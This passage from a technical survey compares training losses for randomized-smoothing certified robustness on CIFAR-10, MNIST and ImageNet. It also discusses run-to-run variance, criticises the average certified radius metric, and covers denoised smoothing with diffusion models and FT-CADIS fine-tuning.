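In all four cases, clean accuracy falls by between 1.2 and 1.6 points for each extra point of certified accuracy at radius 1.5. The first step away from Gaussian training, adding the consistency term with λ = 10, lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 by 14.5 points.

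The two SmoothAdv rows differ in both the number of copies and the attack radius ε. The larger ε probably explains the improvement at large radii, since Salman and colleagues found that using more copies in the attack, not fewer, tends to raise certified accuracy.

The consistency figures come from the earlier version of Jeong and Shin's loss, which had a single weight, λ. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, they raised λ until training failed. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% at λ = 20 to 81.6% at λ = 35, while certified accuracy at radius 2.5 rose from 26.8% to 31.4%. At λ = 40, certified accuracy was 11.3% at every radius. This is the share of 1s in the test set, so the classifier had probably learned to predict 1 for every image.

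A larger penalty weight does not always increase the certified radius. Jeong and Shin also tried penalising the squared difference between the predictions on two noisy copies of an input. Raising the weight of this penalty from 20 to 100 lowered clean accuracy from 93.6% to 91.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.5 from 18.4% to 14.3%.

Jeong, Kim and Shin varied λ, the weight of the worst-case term in CAT-RS, on MNIST at σ = 1.0:

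| λ | Clean accuracy | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 2.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.6% | 81.4% | 35.7% | 12.2% | 1.670 |
| 0.25 | 94.9% | 80.0% | 45.3% | 26.0% | 1.808 |
| 1 | 93.2% | 77.6% | 47.2% | 30.0% | 1.831 |
| 4 | 87.2% | 71.6% | 48.4% | 33.4% | 1.777 |

The average radius is largest at λ = 1, but accuracy at radius 2.5 is still rising at λ = 4. Tuning λ for the average radius can therefore lead to the wrong setting for a particular radius.

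Such sweeps also allow losses to be compared more fairly, at equal clean accuracy. With settings that gave about 94% clean accuracy, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 42.4% for the two-weight version of consistency regularisation, 44.9% for SmoothMix and 46.2% for CAT-RS.

The number of noisy copies M has a different effect in CAT-RS than in MACER. The worst-case term in CAT-RS uses only the most damaging copy, so a larger M gives the search more chances to find a damaging one. But the loss includes this term only when K, a random number drawn using the share of copies classified correctly, equals M, and this happens less often as M rises. For an image with noisy accuracy 0.9, the term applies in 86% of training steps at M = 2, 75% at M = 4 and 58% at M = 8. Clean accuracy falls as M rises, so the stronger search seems to outweigh the less frequent use of the term. The average radius is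 highest at M = 4, where it reaches 0.710.

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, going from one copy to eight also lowered clean accuracy from 75.6% to 70.4% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 21.6% to 27.9%.

### Which differences to trust

Most of these figures come from a single training run per setting. Jeong, Kim and Shin trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 to measure how much the average radius varies between runs. The standard deviation was 0.003 for CAT-RS and consistency regularisation, 0.005 for MACER, 0.006 for SmoothMix and 0.015 for SmoothAdv.

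The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run. Two MACER runs therefore have to differ in average radius by about 0.013, and two SmoothAdv runs by about 0.04, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gain of 0.028 between the two SmoothAdv settings above could therefore be chance, but the 11-point drop in clean accuracy is far too large to be.

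Small test sets also add uncertainty. If exactly one of two networks succeeds on 10% of 500 images, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Differences of one or two points in the MACER sweeps are therefore too small to interpret. For example, clean accuracy is higher at λ = 2 than at λ = 0 by about five images.

Results at some settings may also vary more than the five repeated runs suggest. In the γ sweep, the average radius was 0.712 at γ = 12, 0.634 at γ = 14 and 0.695 at γ = 16. A smooth effect of γ is unlikely to produce that dip, so the run at γ = 14 probably went badly.

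Jang and colleagues tested λ at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 on 1,000 images. With each increase in λ, the average radius rose by only about 0.01 and clean accuracy fell. The consistent trend is stronger evidence than any single step, because if λ had no effect, five results would fall into a given order by chance only once in 120 times.

### Choosing settings for a required radius

The choice should start from the radius that the application needs, and the settings should maximise certified accuracy at that radius subject to an acceptable clean accuracy. For MACER, the results of Zhai and colleagues suggest these starting points:

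| Required radius | σ | Other settings | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | λ = 12, γ = 8 | 81% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | λ = 16, γ = 8 | 78% | 46% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | λ = 2, γ = 8 | 70% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | λ = 12, γ = 12 | 56% | 26% |
| 1.75 | 1.0 | λ = 0, then 12; γ = 8 | 45% | 22% |

A low noise level with a strong penalty can be better than a high noise level with a weak one. At radius 0.75, the best networks at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 both certify 46% of images, but clean accuracy is 78% at σ = 0.25 and 66% at σ = 0.5 (with λ = 4). The lower noise level remains competitive up to a radius of about 3 times its σ. At 3.5σ, close to the sampling limit, the higher noise level certifies more images. For σ = 0.5, that radius is 1.75, where the best network certifies only 17%.

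Using λ = 12 would raise certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 36% to 38%, but it would lower clean accuracy from 70% to 60%. A two-point gain measured on 500 images is too uncertain to justify that loss.

The weights do not carry over from one loss to another. On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues increase λ from 1 to 2 to 4, doubling it each time σ doubles, and the weights for CAT-RS follow the same pattern. But for consistency regularisation, the best weight falls as σ rises.

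Settings may also need retuning for a different network. Jeong and Shin applied the SmoothAdv settings that gave the largest average radius on ResNet-110 to the smaller ResNet-20. The average radius was 0.682, lower than the 0.692 from the milder default. Certified accuracy at radius 1.75 still rose, from 14.6% to 22.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 63.0% to 50.8%.

A practical way to search is to start with a small weight and double it until certified accuracy at the required radius stops improving. The search and the final test should use different images, since choosing the best of many settings on the test set inflates the result. At 15 seconds per image, certifying 500 held-out images takes about two hours per setting. Repeating the training of the two or three best candidates shows whether their differences are larger than chance would produce.

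## Which losses help, and on which inputs

Sun and colleagues compared six training methods under one protocol. They certified each network with 100,000 noise samples per image, using ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Where the original authors had released their networks, Sun and colleagues tested those, and they trained the rest with the published settings. For Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 they used four noisy copies per image, since most of the newer losses also use several. The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

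| Training | σ = 0.25: clean | σ = 0.25: r = 0.75 | σ = 0.5: clean | σ = 0.5: r = 1.5 | σ = 1.0: clean | σ = 1.0: r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3% | 32.4% | 68.7% | 9.4% | 51.5% | 2.3% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 40.8% | 64.7% | 19.2% | 39.5% | 13.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 47.5% | 65.3% | 19.5% | 43.7% | 13.4% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 46.0% | 64.1% | 22.6% | 45.7% | 11.6% |
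| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 45.0% | 60.6% | 26.4% | 42.4% | 13.6% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 48.2% | 62.3% | 27.1% | 43.2% | 14.2% |

At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS certifies 48.2% of the images at radius 0.75, compared with 32.4% for Gaussian training, but its clean accuracy is 5 points lower. The other losses in the table also lower clean accuracy, by 3 to 12 points, and raise certified accuracy at the large radius by 8 to 18 points.

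Gaussian training has the largest share of images above any noisy-accuracy threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65, which corresponds to radii of up to about 0.4σ. At higher thresholds, at least one of the other losses has a larger share.

On ImageNet, fewer networks were available:

| Training | σ = 0.25: clean | σ = 0.25: r = 0.5 | σ = 0.5: clean | σ = 0.5: r = 1.5 | σ = 1.0: clean | σ = 1.0: r = 3.0 |
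|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 28.6% | 43.6% | 12.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 36.8% | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| Consistency | – | – | 55.0% | 34.8% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| SmoothMix | – | – | 54.6% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 20.4% |
| CAT-RS | – | – | – | – | 43.6% | 20.2% |

Clean accuracy drops less here, by at most 4 points, and CAT-RS loses none. ImageNet tests usually cover only 500 images, so a one-point difference is five images. The Gaussian baseline also seems to be the original one, with one noisy copy per image, while CAT-RS used two.

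MACER is missing from this table, but Zhai and colleagues reported that it beat Gaussian training on ImageNet at every radius they listed, including zero. At σ = 0.5, its clean accuracy was 64%, compared with 57%. They trained MACER with two noisy copies of each image and for 120 passes through the data instead of 90. On CIFAR-10, the higher clean accuracy came from changes like these rather than from the hinge penalty, and the same may be true on ImageNet.

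A loss that does well on CIFAR-10 can do badly on a dataset with more classes. Jeong, Kim and Shin compared losses on CIFAR-100, using the settings from CIFAR-10 and a one-copy Gaussian baseline. At σ = 0.5, consistency regularisation lowered clean accuracy from 36.5% to 24.3% and raised the average certified radius only from 0.259 to 0.275. CAT-RS lowered clean accuracy only to 35.8% and raised the average radius to 0.368. A smaller consistency weight might have done better, but they did not tune the weight for CIFAR-100.

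### Baselines and reruns

How much a loss appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. This table collects average certified radii on CIFAR-10 from the MACER paper (2020), the CAT-RS paper (2022) and the comparison by Sun and colleagues (2024):

| Training | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training, one copy, 2020 | 0.416 | 0.491 | 0.458 |
| Gaussian training, one copy, 2022 | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.511 |
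| Gaussian training, four copies, 2024 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| MACER, original, 2020 | 0.556 | 0.726 | 0.792 |
| MACER, rerun, 2022 | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 |
| MACER, rerun, 2024 | 0.529 | 0.680 | 0.760 |

At σ = 0.25, MACER's advantage over Gaussian training was 0.140 in the original paper but is 0.043 with the later figures for both methods. At σ = 1.0, the advantage shrinks less, from 0.334 to 0.226.

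Neither later paper explains why MACER's score fell. One possible reason is that Zhai and colleagues seem to have chosen λ based on results on the test images, which tends to inflate the chosen setting's score.

These differences are large enough to change rankings. Zhai and colleagues reported a larger average radius for MACER than for SmoothAdv at all three noise levels. Sun and colleagues found the reverse at all three, though the gap at σ = 0.5 was only 0.004.

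On MNIST at σ = 1.0, MACER originally scored 1.520 and Gaussian training 1.417. When Jeong, Kim and Shin repeated the comparison, both scores rose, but Gaussian training came out ahead, 1.619 to 1.598.

A weak baseline can also make a loss appear to reduce clean accuracy less than it does. At σ = 0.25, CAT-RS has a clean accuracy of 76.3%, which is 5 points below the four-copy baseline's 81.3%. Jeong, Kim and Shin compared it with one-copy Gaussian training, which reaches 76.6%, so CAT-RS seemed to enlarge the radius while losing only 0.3 points of accuracy.

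Sun and colleagues are also inconsistent about this. Their main CIFAR-10 comparison uses the four-copy baseline throughout, but their ablation study, which tests parts of their method separately, uses the one-copy baseline at σ = 0.5. The average radius there is 0.525 instead of 0.562, so gains measured against the one-copy baseline are too large by 0.037.

### Training time

Zhai and colleagues timed three methods at σ = 0.25, on one graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and on four for ImageNet:

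| Training | CIFAR-10: passes | CIFAR-10: hours | ImageNet: passes | ImageNet: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training, one copy | 150 | 1.3 | 90 | 53.9 |
| MACER | 440 | 61.6 | 120 | 117.9 |
| SmoothAdv | 150 | 82.9 | 90 | 193.1 |

MACER took 21 hours to train for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10. The training times of MACER and SmoothAdv are closer on ImageNet, because MACER used 2 noisy copies of each image there instead of 16, and SmoothAdv used 1 copy and 2 search steps instead of 8 copies and 10 steps.

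At this speed, Gaussian training with four copies would take about 5 hours on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, MACER's rerun beats the one-copy baseline by 0.105, and using four copies instead of one closes 0.062 of that gap. At σ = 1.0, the gap is 0.249 and the extra copies close only 0.023 of it, so MACER's extra computation is worthwhile mainly at high noise.

Training times from different papers are hard to compare. SmoothAdv took 63 times as long as Gaussian training in the tests by Zhai and colleagues, but only five times as long in those by Jeong, Kim and Shin. Jeong, Kim and Shin used four noisy copies of each input instead of eight, but that should only have halved the ratio.

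### The case against average certified radius

Most claims of progress in this field rest on average certified radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten changed the base classifier and claimed the best results so far, and seven of these based the claim on average certified radius alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius.

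Their first objection is that a classifier that has learned nothing can score as high as one likes. Suppose it always returns the most common of K classes. On images of that class it never errs under noise, so sampling certifies the largest possible radius. At least 1/K of the images belong to that class, and therefore

average certified radius ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

where N is the number of noise samples and α the permitted error probability. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. To exceed a target average M, it is enough to take

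N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ)

(The published proof prints this fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.)

With ten classes, the extreme form of the theorem matters little. The largest average radius that Sun and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is 0.844, at σ = 1.0, and a constant classifier would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ noise samples per image to match it. But with the usual 100,000 samples, the constant classifier still reaches an average radius of 0.38, about 70% of what Gaussian training achieves at that noise level.

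The number of samples can also reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues take two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always gives the same answer, and the other has a noisy accuracy of 0.9 on every input. Their average certified radii are:

| Noise samples | Constant classifier | Noisy accuracy 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
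| 100,000 | about 1.9 | about 1.3 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of samples increases, and the constant classifier stays ahead above 200 samples. After smoothing, the second classifier is right on every input, while the constant one is no better than a coin toss.

Certified accuracy shows differences that the average hides. With 100,000 samples, the second classifier certifies every input at radius 1.0 and none at 1.5, while the constant classifier certifies half of them at both. The second classifier therefore gives no guarantee to an application facing changes of length 1.5, which is a reason to state the radius, as the average does not.

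The third objection is that the radius grows steeply when noisy accuracy is close to 1. Raising an input's noisy accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average radius as raising another input's from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues say that removing the last errors on an easy input may be just as hard as making the larger improvement on the other, but they argue that a researcher who wants a higher average has a strong reason to try.

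### Do the losses neglect hard inputs?

None of the losses optimises the average certified radius directly, so they need not share its bias. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at the trained networks. They formally define p_A as the probability of the most likely class, but they treat the share of inputs with p_A of at least one half as clean accuracy, which makes sense only if p_A is the probability of the correct class. Reading this share as noisy accuracy fits their results.

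All the other losses produce more images with noisy accuracy close to 1, and more with noisy accuracy close to 0, than Gaussian training does. The same holds for the networks tested on ImageNet. Between 20% and 50% of CIFAR-10 images have a noisy accuracy below one half, depending on the noise level and loss.

They also measured how strongly each image pulls on the network's weights. For CIFAR-10 networks trained at σ = 0.5, the average gradient norms were:

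| Training | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Ratio | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

CAT-RS has both the highest ratio and the largest average radius, and Gaussian training has the lowest of each. Among the other methods, the ratio and radius are only loosely related. Consistency regularisation, for example, has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a larger average radius. The ratio is also measured after training, when a Gaussian-trained network has little left to learn from easy inputs. The distribution of noisy accuracy is therefore the better evidence, since it measures results on the images themselves.

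The emphasis in CAT-RS is deliberate. Jeong, Kim and Shin hoped to protect accuracy on hard inputs by requiring less robustness on them. Clean accuracy was still 5 to 8 points lower than with the stronger baseline, depending on σ.

Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on whom it harms. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a large average certified radius but never learns certain difficult faces.

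### Gaussian training that favours easy inputs

If attention to easy inputs explains the progress, then adding it to Gaussian training should reproduce that progress. Sun and colleagues made three changes, all of which take effect after a warm-up of 60 or 70 passes on CIFAR-10:

- They discard hard images. The network classifies 100 noisy copies of each training image, and images with a noisy accuracy below 0.4 or 0.5 leave the training set for good. This keeps 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. The number of training steps stays the same, so the remaining images appear more often.
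- They show easy images more often. Every ten passes, they estimate a lower limit on each image's noisy accuracy from 16 copies and set its sampling weight to max(1, Φ⁻¹(limit)/Φ⁻¹(0.75)).
- They replace random noise with the fixed-length noise search described earlier.

The weighting is mild. If the network classifies all 16 copies correctly, the lower limit is 0.866 and the weight is 1.64. With one error the weight is about 1.13, and with two or more it is 1.

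With all three changes, the average certified radii on CIFAR-10 were 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Only the last difference is convincing. Three repeated runs at σ = 0.25 averaged 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS, and the gap at σ = 0.5 is no larger than the usual variation between runs. Matching CAT-RS, the best existing loss, was still enough to support the argument.

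The ImageNet experiments left out the reweighting to save time and used a separate Gaussian-trained network to decide which images to discard. This recovered 95%, 96% and 85% of the best existing loss's gain in average radius over Gaussian training.

The ablation study shows what each change contributes. At the two noise levels with the four-copy baseline, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Changes | σ = 0.25: average radius | σ = 0.25: clean | σ = 0.25: r = 0.75 | σ = 1.0: average radius | σ = 1.0: clean | σ = 1.0: r = 2.5 |
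|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 81.3% | 32.4% | 0.534 | 51.5% | 2.3% |
| Discard | 0.515 | 81.2% | 36.8% | 0.665 | 46.8% | 7.4% |
| Reweight | 0.512 | 81.3% | 36.3% | 0.695 | 49.9% | 7.1% |
| Search | 0.537 | 76.7% | 44.3% | 0.690 | 47.3% | 8.4% |
| Discard and reweight | 0.523 | 81.1% | 38.3% | 0.736 | 48.8% | 8.7% |
| Discard and search | 0.550 | 77.4% | 45.4% | 0.771 | 47.0% | 11.6% |
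| Reweight and search | 0.554 | 75.0% | 48.1% | 0.818 | 39.7% | 15.8% |
| All three | 0.564 | 76.6% | 48.3% | 0.844 | 42.0% | 16.1% |

In the table, each change increases the average radius, alone or in combination. At σ = 0.25, discarding and reweighting together lower clean accuracy by 0.2 points, while the noise search alone lowers it by 4.6. Adding the discard step to the other two changes raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points at σ = 0.25 and 2.3 points at σ = 1.0. These results do not fit the idea that neglecting hard images is what lowers clean accuracy.

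The results at σ = 0.5 are similar when the baseline is the four-copy one instead of the one in the ablation study. Discarding and reweighting lower clean accuracy only from 68.7% to 68.5% and raise certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.7% to 32.4%. With all three changes, lengthening the search from two steps to ten lowers clean accuracy from 66.2% to 54.1%.

At σ = 1.0, discarding used alone removes 42% of the training images and lowers clean accuracy by 4.7 points. It does less harm at lower noise, probably because the network would have misclassified the discarded images anyway, so training on them used up steps without making them correct. Most of the accuracy loss at those noise levels comes from the search for difficult noise, which SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and CAT-RS also use in some form.

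Discarding and reweighting are therefore worth trying before the more elaborate losses. They need no search for adversarial noise, only an occasional extra check of the training images. At σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, they improve certified accuracy at every nonzero radius in the tables, though the evidence is one run per setting on one dataset.

### Comparing losses at each radius

Sun and colleagues grant that the newer losses, like their own method, raise certified accuracy at large radii, and that the field has made real progress. They want researchers to stop using average certified radius and to report two other things instead.

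When everyone certifies with the same number of samples, they recommend giving the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. This matches how someone with a required radius would choose a network. Applied to their own CIFAR-10 results, it gives:

| Radius | Gaussian training | MACER | SmoothAdv | CAT-RS | Easy-input training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 78.7% | 73.4% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
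| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.3% | 65.6% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 55.9% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| 0.75 | 34.0% | 42.1% | 47.5% | 48.2% | 48.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 34.0% | 33.7% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 23.8% | 24.0% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 20.6% |

"Easy-input training" is Gaussian training with all three changes. The newer losses do well by this measure. CAT-RS beats Gaussian training at every radius in the table except zero, by 1.4 points at radius 0.25 and by about 14 points at radii from 0.75 to 1.5. The problem with average certified radius is thus a problem with the metric, and most of the newer losses' gains remain under a better one. The better metric also shows that these losses reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

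For cases where the number of samples varies, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of noisy accuracy, estimated with a large number of samples. Anyone can then work out the certified accuracy for a smaller number without running the network again. Suppose σ = 1.0, the confidence level is 99%, and a device can process only 100 samples per image. Certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires a noisy accuracy of about 0.81. In their network, 31.6% of test images reach that level, and this is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% under the standard procedure.

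Under this measure, one network is better than another only if it has more images above every noisy accuracy from 0.5 to 1. CAT-RS is better than SmoothAdv and consistency regularisation at σ = 0.25, better than SmoothMix at σ = 0.5, and better than SmoothMix and MACER at σ = 1.0. None of the losses is better than Gaussian training, because Gaussian training always has the most images above noisy accuracies near 0.5.

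Many comparisons therefore have no clear winner, which led Zhai and colleagues to adopt the average certified radius. Choosing a winner by a single number requires an assumption about which radii matter. The average weights all radii equally, up to a limit set by the noise level and the number of samples, and that weighting suits few applications.

### Evaluation since 2025

Later papers differ in how they evaluate certified classifiers. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues, among other complaints, that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging a certification scheme. *CEAR* (2026), which studies ensembles of networks, reports certified accuracy across radii and noise levels on three image datasets, so readers can choose the best noise level for the radius they need.

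Average certified radius remains in use. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes it as an integral over the distribution of p_A:

average certified radius = ∫ R(p) · Pr(p) dp, for p from 0.5 to 1

Here R(p) is the radius that sampling certifies for an input with p_A = p, and Pr(p) is the density of such inputs in the dataset. The paper uses this form to estimate how far the average falls when certification uses fewer samples. This accounts for the sample count, but the average still gives heavy weight to easy inputs.

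*Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports certified accuracy at each radius instead of an average radius. Three of the four researchers who argued against the average worked on the paper. Sun and colleagues certify with 10,000 samples instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest possible radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ, so an average radius from their networks would not have been comparable with older averages.

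In one experiment, their system sends each image to one of two specialists, either a fine-tuned classifier at σ = 0.25 or the network they had trained to favour easy inputs, at σ = 1.0. They describe the easy-input network as the best available at large radii. This pair gave a better trade-off between accuracy and radius than a pair of weaker specialists. A network's poor performance on hard inputs matters less when another network handles those inputs.

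## Training losses with pretrained models, denoisers and ensembles

Most of the losses described so far train the base classifier from scratch on noisy images. Large classifiers trained on clean photographs recognise objects far better, but they fail under heavy noise. Denoised smoothing makes them usable by removing noise from each noisy copy of an image before they classify it. Ensembles combine several networks into one base classifier. Both methods can raise certified accuracy without changing the loss, which leaves open how much a special loss still adds.

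### Denoised smoothing

The base classifier in denoised smoothing has two parts, a denoiser D and an ordinary classifier h:

f(x + δ) = h(D(x + δ))

The smoothing theorem covers this pair without a new proof. Salman and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from images. At step t of its training, the input is

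√α_t · image + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where α_t falls as the noise gets heavier. Carlini and colleagues pick the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ² and multiply the noisy copy by √α_t. The copy then has the same mixture of image and noise as the model's training inputs, and a single denoising step cleans it. Diffusion models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so σ doubles in this formula. For σ = 0.5, α_t is 0.5.

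Jang and colleagues collected the best certified accuracy of each method across noise levels:

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10: r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10: r = 1.0 | CIFAR-10: r = 1.5 | ImageNet: r = 0.5 | ImageNet: r = 1.0 | ImageNet: r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training from scratch | 43% | 22% | 14% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv from scratch | 58% | 38% | 29% | 56% | 45% | 28% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 41% | 19% | 13% | 33% | 14% | – |
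| Denoised smoothing, 2021 | 42% | 19% | 6% | 41% | 24% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, 2023, classifier unchanged | 63.0% | 32.1% | – | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| FT-CADIS, 2024 | 68.4% | 39.9% | 24.2% | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |

At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, SmoothAdv improves certified accuracy by 8 points over Gaussian training. The diffusion denoiser and pretrained classifier improve it by 17 points without training on a robustness loss. The 17-point gain combines the effects of the denoiser, a much larger classifier and extra training data.

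On CIFAR-10, the loss matters more. SmoothAdv beats the 2023 pipeline at radius 1.0 with a classifier of 1.7 million parameters, compared with 86 million in the pipeline. At radius 1.5, it also beats FT-CADIS, the highest-scoring denoised method. A likely reason is that heavy noise leaves little of a very small image for the denoiser to recover.

Papers can report different scores for the same pipeline. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues measured 57.0% for the unchanged 2023 pipeline at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.0% in the table. They used fewer noise samples, but that should account for only about one percentage point of the difference.

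### Fine-tuning on denoised images

Under heavy noise, a denoiser can produce a clean-looking picture of the wrong object. Jang and colleagues call such pictures hallucinated. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy on every denoised copy trains the classifier to attach the original label to them. FT-CADIS (fine-tuning with confidence-aware denoised image selection) is designed to avoid this. Its loss has the same structure as that of CAT-RS:

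loss = selective cross-entropy + λ · masked adversarial loss

For each training image, FT-CADIS makes M denoised copies and keeps those that the classifier currently labels correctly. The first term adds up the cross-entropies of the kept copies and divides by M. If the classifier gets every copy wrong, the term uses only the copy with the highest score for the correct class.

The second term applies only if the classifier labels all M copies correctly. It moves each denoised copy by up to ε to make the prediction differ as much as possible from the average prediction over the copies, then uses the worst result. The search changes only the denoiser's output, so its gradients do not have to pass through the diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, the main setting is ε = 0.25, a quarter of the distance used in CAT-RS.

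Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 on four copies. FT-CADIS drops the last copy, so the first term is 0.21 and the adversarial term is zero. Ordinary cross-entropy over all four copies would be 0.79. If the last probability were 0.7, all four copies would count, and the adversarial term would apply with a target of 0.75 for the correct class.

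This rule cannot distinguish a hallucinated image from a recognisable one that the classifier gets wrong. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training step, so copies can return as the classifier improves. When they fixed the selection at the start, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 fell from 0.783 to 0.626.

### What the FT-CADIS loss adds

On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues used the same denoiser and classifier as Carlini and colleagues, who had also fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images with plain cross-entropy. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the loss. The first three radii below are for σ = 0.25 and the last is for σ = 0.5:

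| Fine-tuning | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | Clean, σ = 0.25 | Clean, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% | 88.1% | 77.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% | 91.2% | 81.5% |
| FT-CADIS | 80.3% | 68.4% | 54.5% | 39.9% | 88.7% | 74.9% |

Cross-entropy improves the results in every column. Replacing it with the FT-CADIS loss adds another 1 to 6 points of certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 2.5 points at σ = 0.25 and 6.6 points at σ = 0.5. The two groups' fine-tuning schedules may also differ, which could explain part of the gap.

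An ablation with a shared setup avoids that problem. It used σ = 1.0 and 1,000 test images:

| Loss | Average certified radius | Clean accuracy | r = 0.5 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all copies | 0.633 | 54.4% | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| Cross-entropy on all copies, masked adversarial term | 0.726 | 52.4% | 40.4% | 21.9% |
| Full FT-CADIS | 0.784 | 48.1% | 40.6% | 23.7% |
| Selected copies, adversarial term on every image | 0.374 | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% |

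The adversarial term accounts for 0.093 of the 0.151 gain in average radius, and dropping the misclassified copies accounts for the rest. Jang and colleagues introduced this selection to protect accuracy, but clean accuracy is 4.3 points lower with it. In the last row, the classifier is right on about a tenth of the images at every radius, so it probably gives almost every image the same class. Restricting the adversarial term to images whose copies are all classified correctly is therefore essential.

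The loss also helps a small classifier. With a ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5, FT-CADIS reached an average radius of 0.754, compared with 0.669 for the diffusion pipeline with the same network. Switching to the 86-million-parameter classifier raised the average radius to 0.806. The baseline appears to have had no fine-tuning, so the gain from 0.669 to 0.754 includes the benefit of adapting to denoised images.

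On ImageNet, several things changed at once. Carlini and colleagues used an unmodified classifier with 305 million parameters. Jang and colleagues used one with 87 million, pretrained on different data, and fine-tuned it through LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Each cell gives certified accuracy, followed by clean accuracy:

| Pipeline | r = 0.5, σ = 0.25 | r = 1.0, σ = 0.5 | r = 1.5, σ = 0.5 | r = 2.0, σ = 1.0 |
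|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1%, 82.8% | 54.3%, 77.1% | 38.1%, 77.1% | 29.5%, 60.0% |
| FT-CADIS | 71.9%, 81.1% | 60.1%, 77.0% | 45.8%, 77.0% | 39.4%, 66.2% |

The FT-CADIS classifier is smaller, so the improvement cannot come from a larger classifier. But Jang and colleagues did not fine-tune the same classifier with plain cross-entropy on ImageNet, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from the loss. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by 6 points at σ = 1.0. This rise probably comes from fine-tuning itself or from the different classifier, because on CIFAR-10 cross-entropy raised clean accuracy and the FT-CADIS loss lowered it.

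Denoising makes certification much slower. Jang and colleagues needed about nine minutes to certify each CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 samples. Each ImageNet image took about four minutes with 10,000 samples, even with eight GPUs in parallel.

### A network that chooses the noise level

Dual smoothing, in which a second smoothed network picks σ for each input, usually relies on denoised smoothing for both networks. If the classifier has a radius of 1.2 but the choice of σ is certified only up to 0.5, the final radius is 0.5. The second network therefore needs a large certified radius of its own, and Sun and colleagues train it with

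loss = w · [soft-label cross-entropy + v · consistency term]

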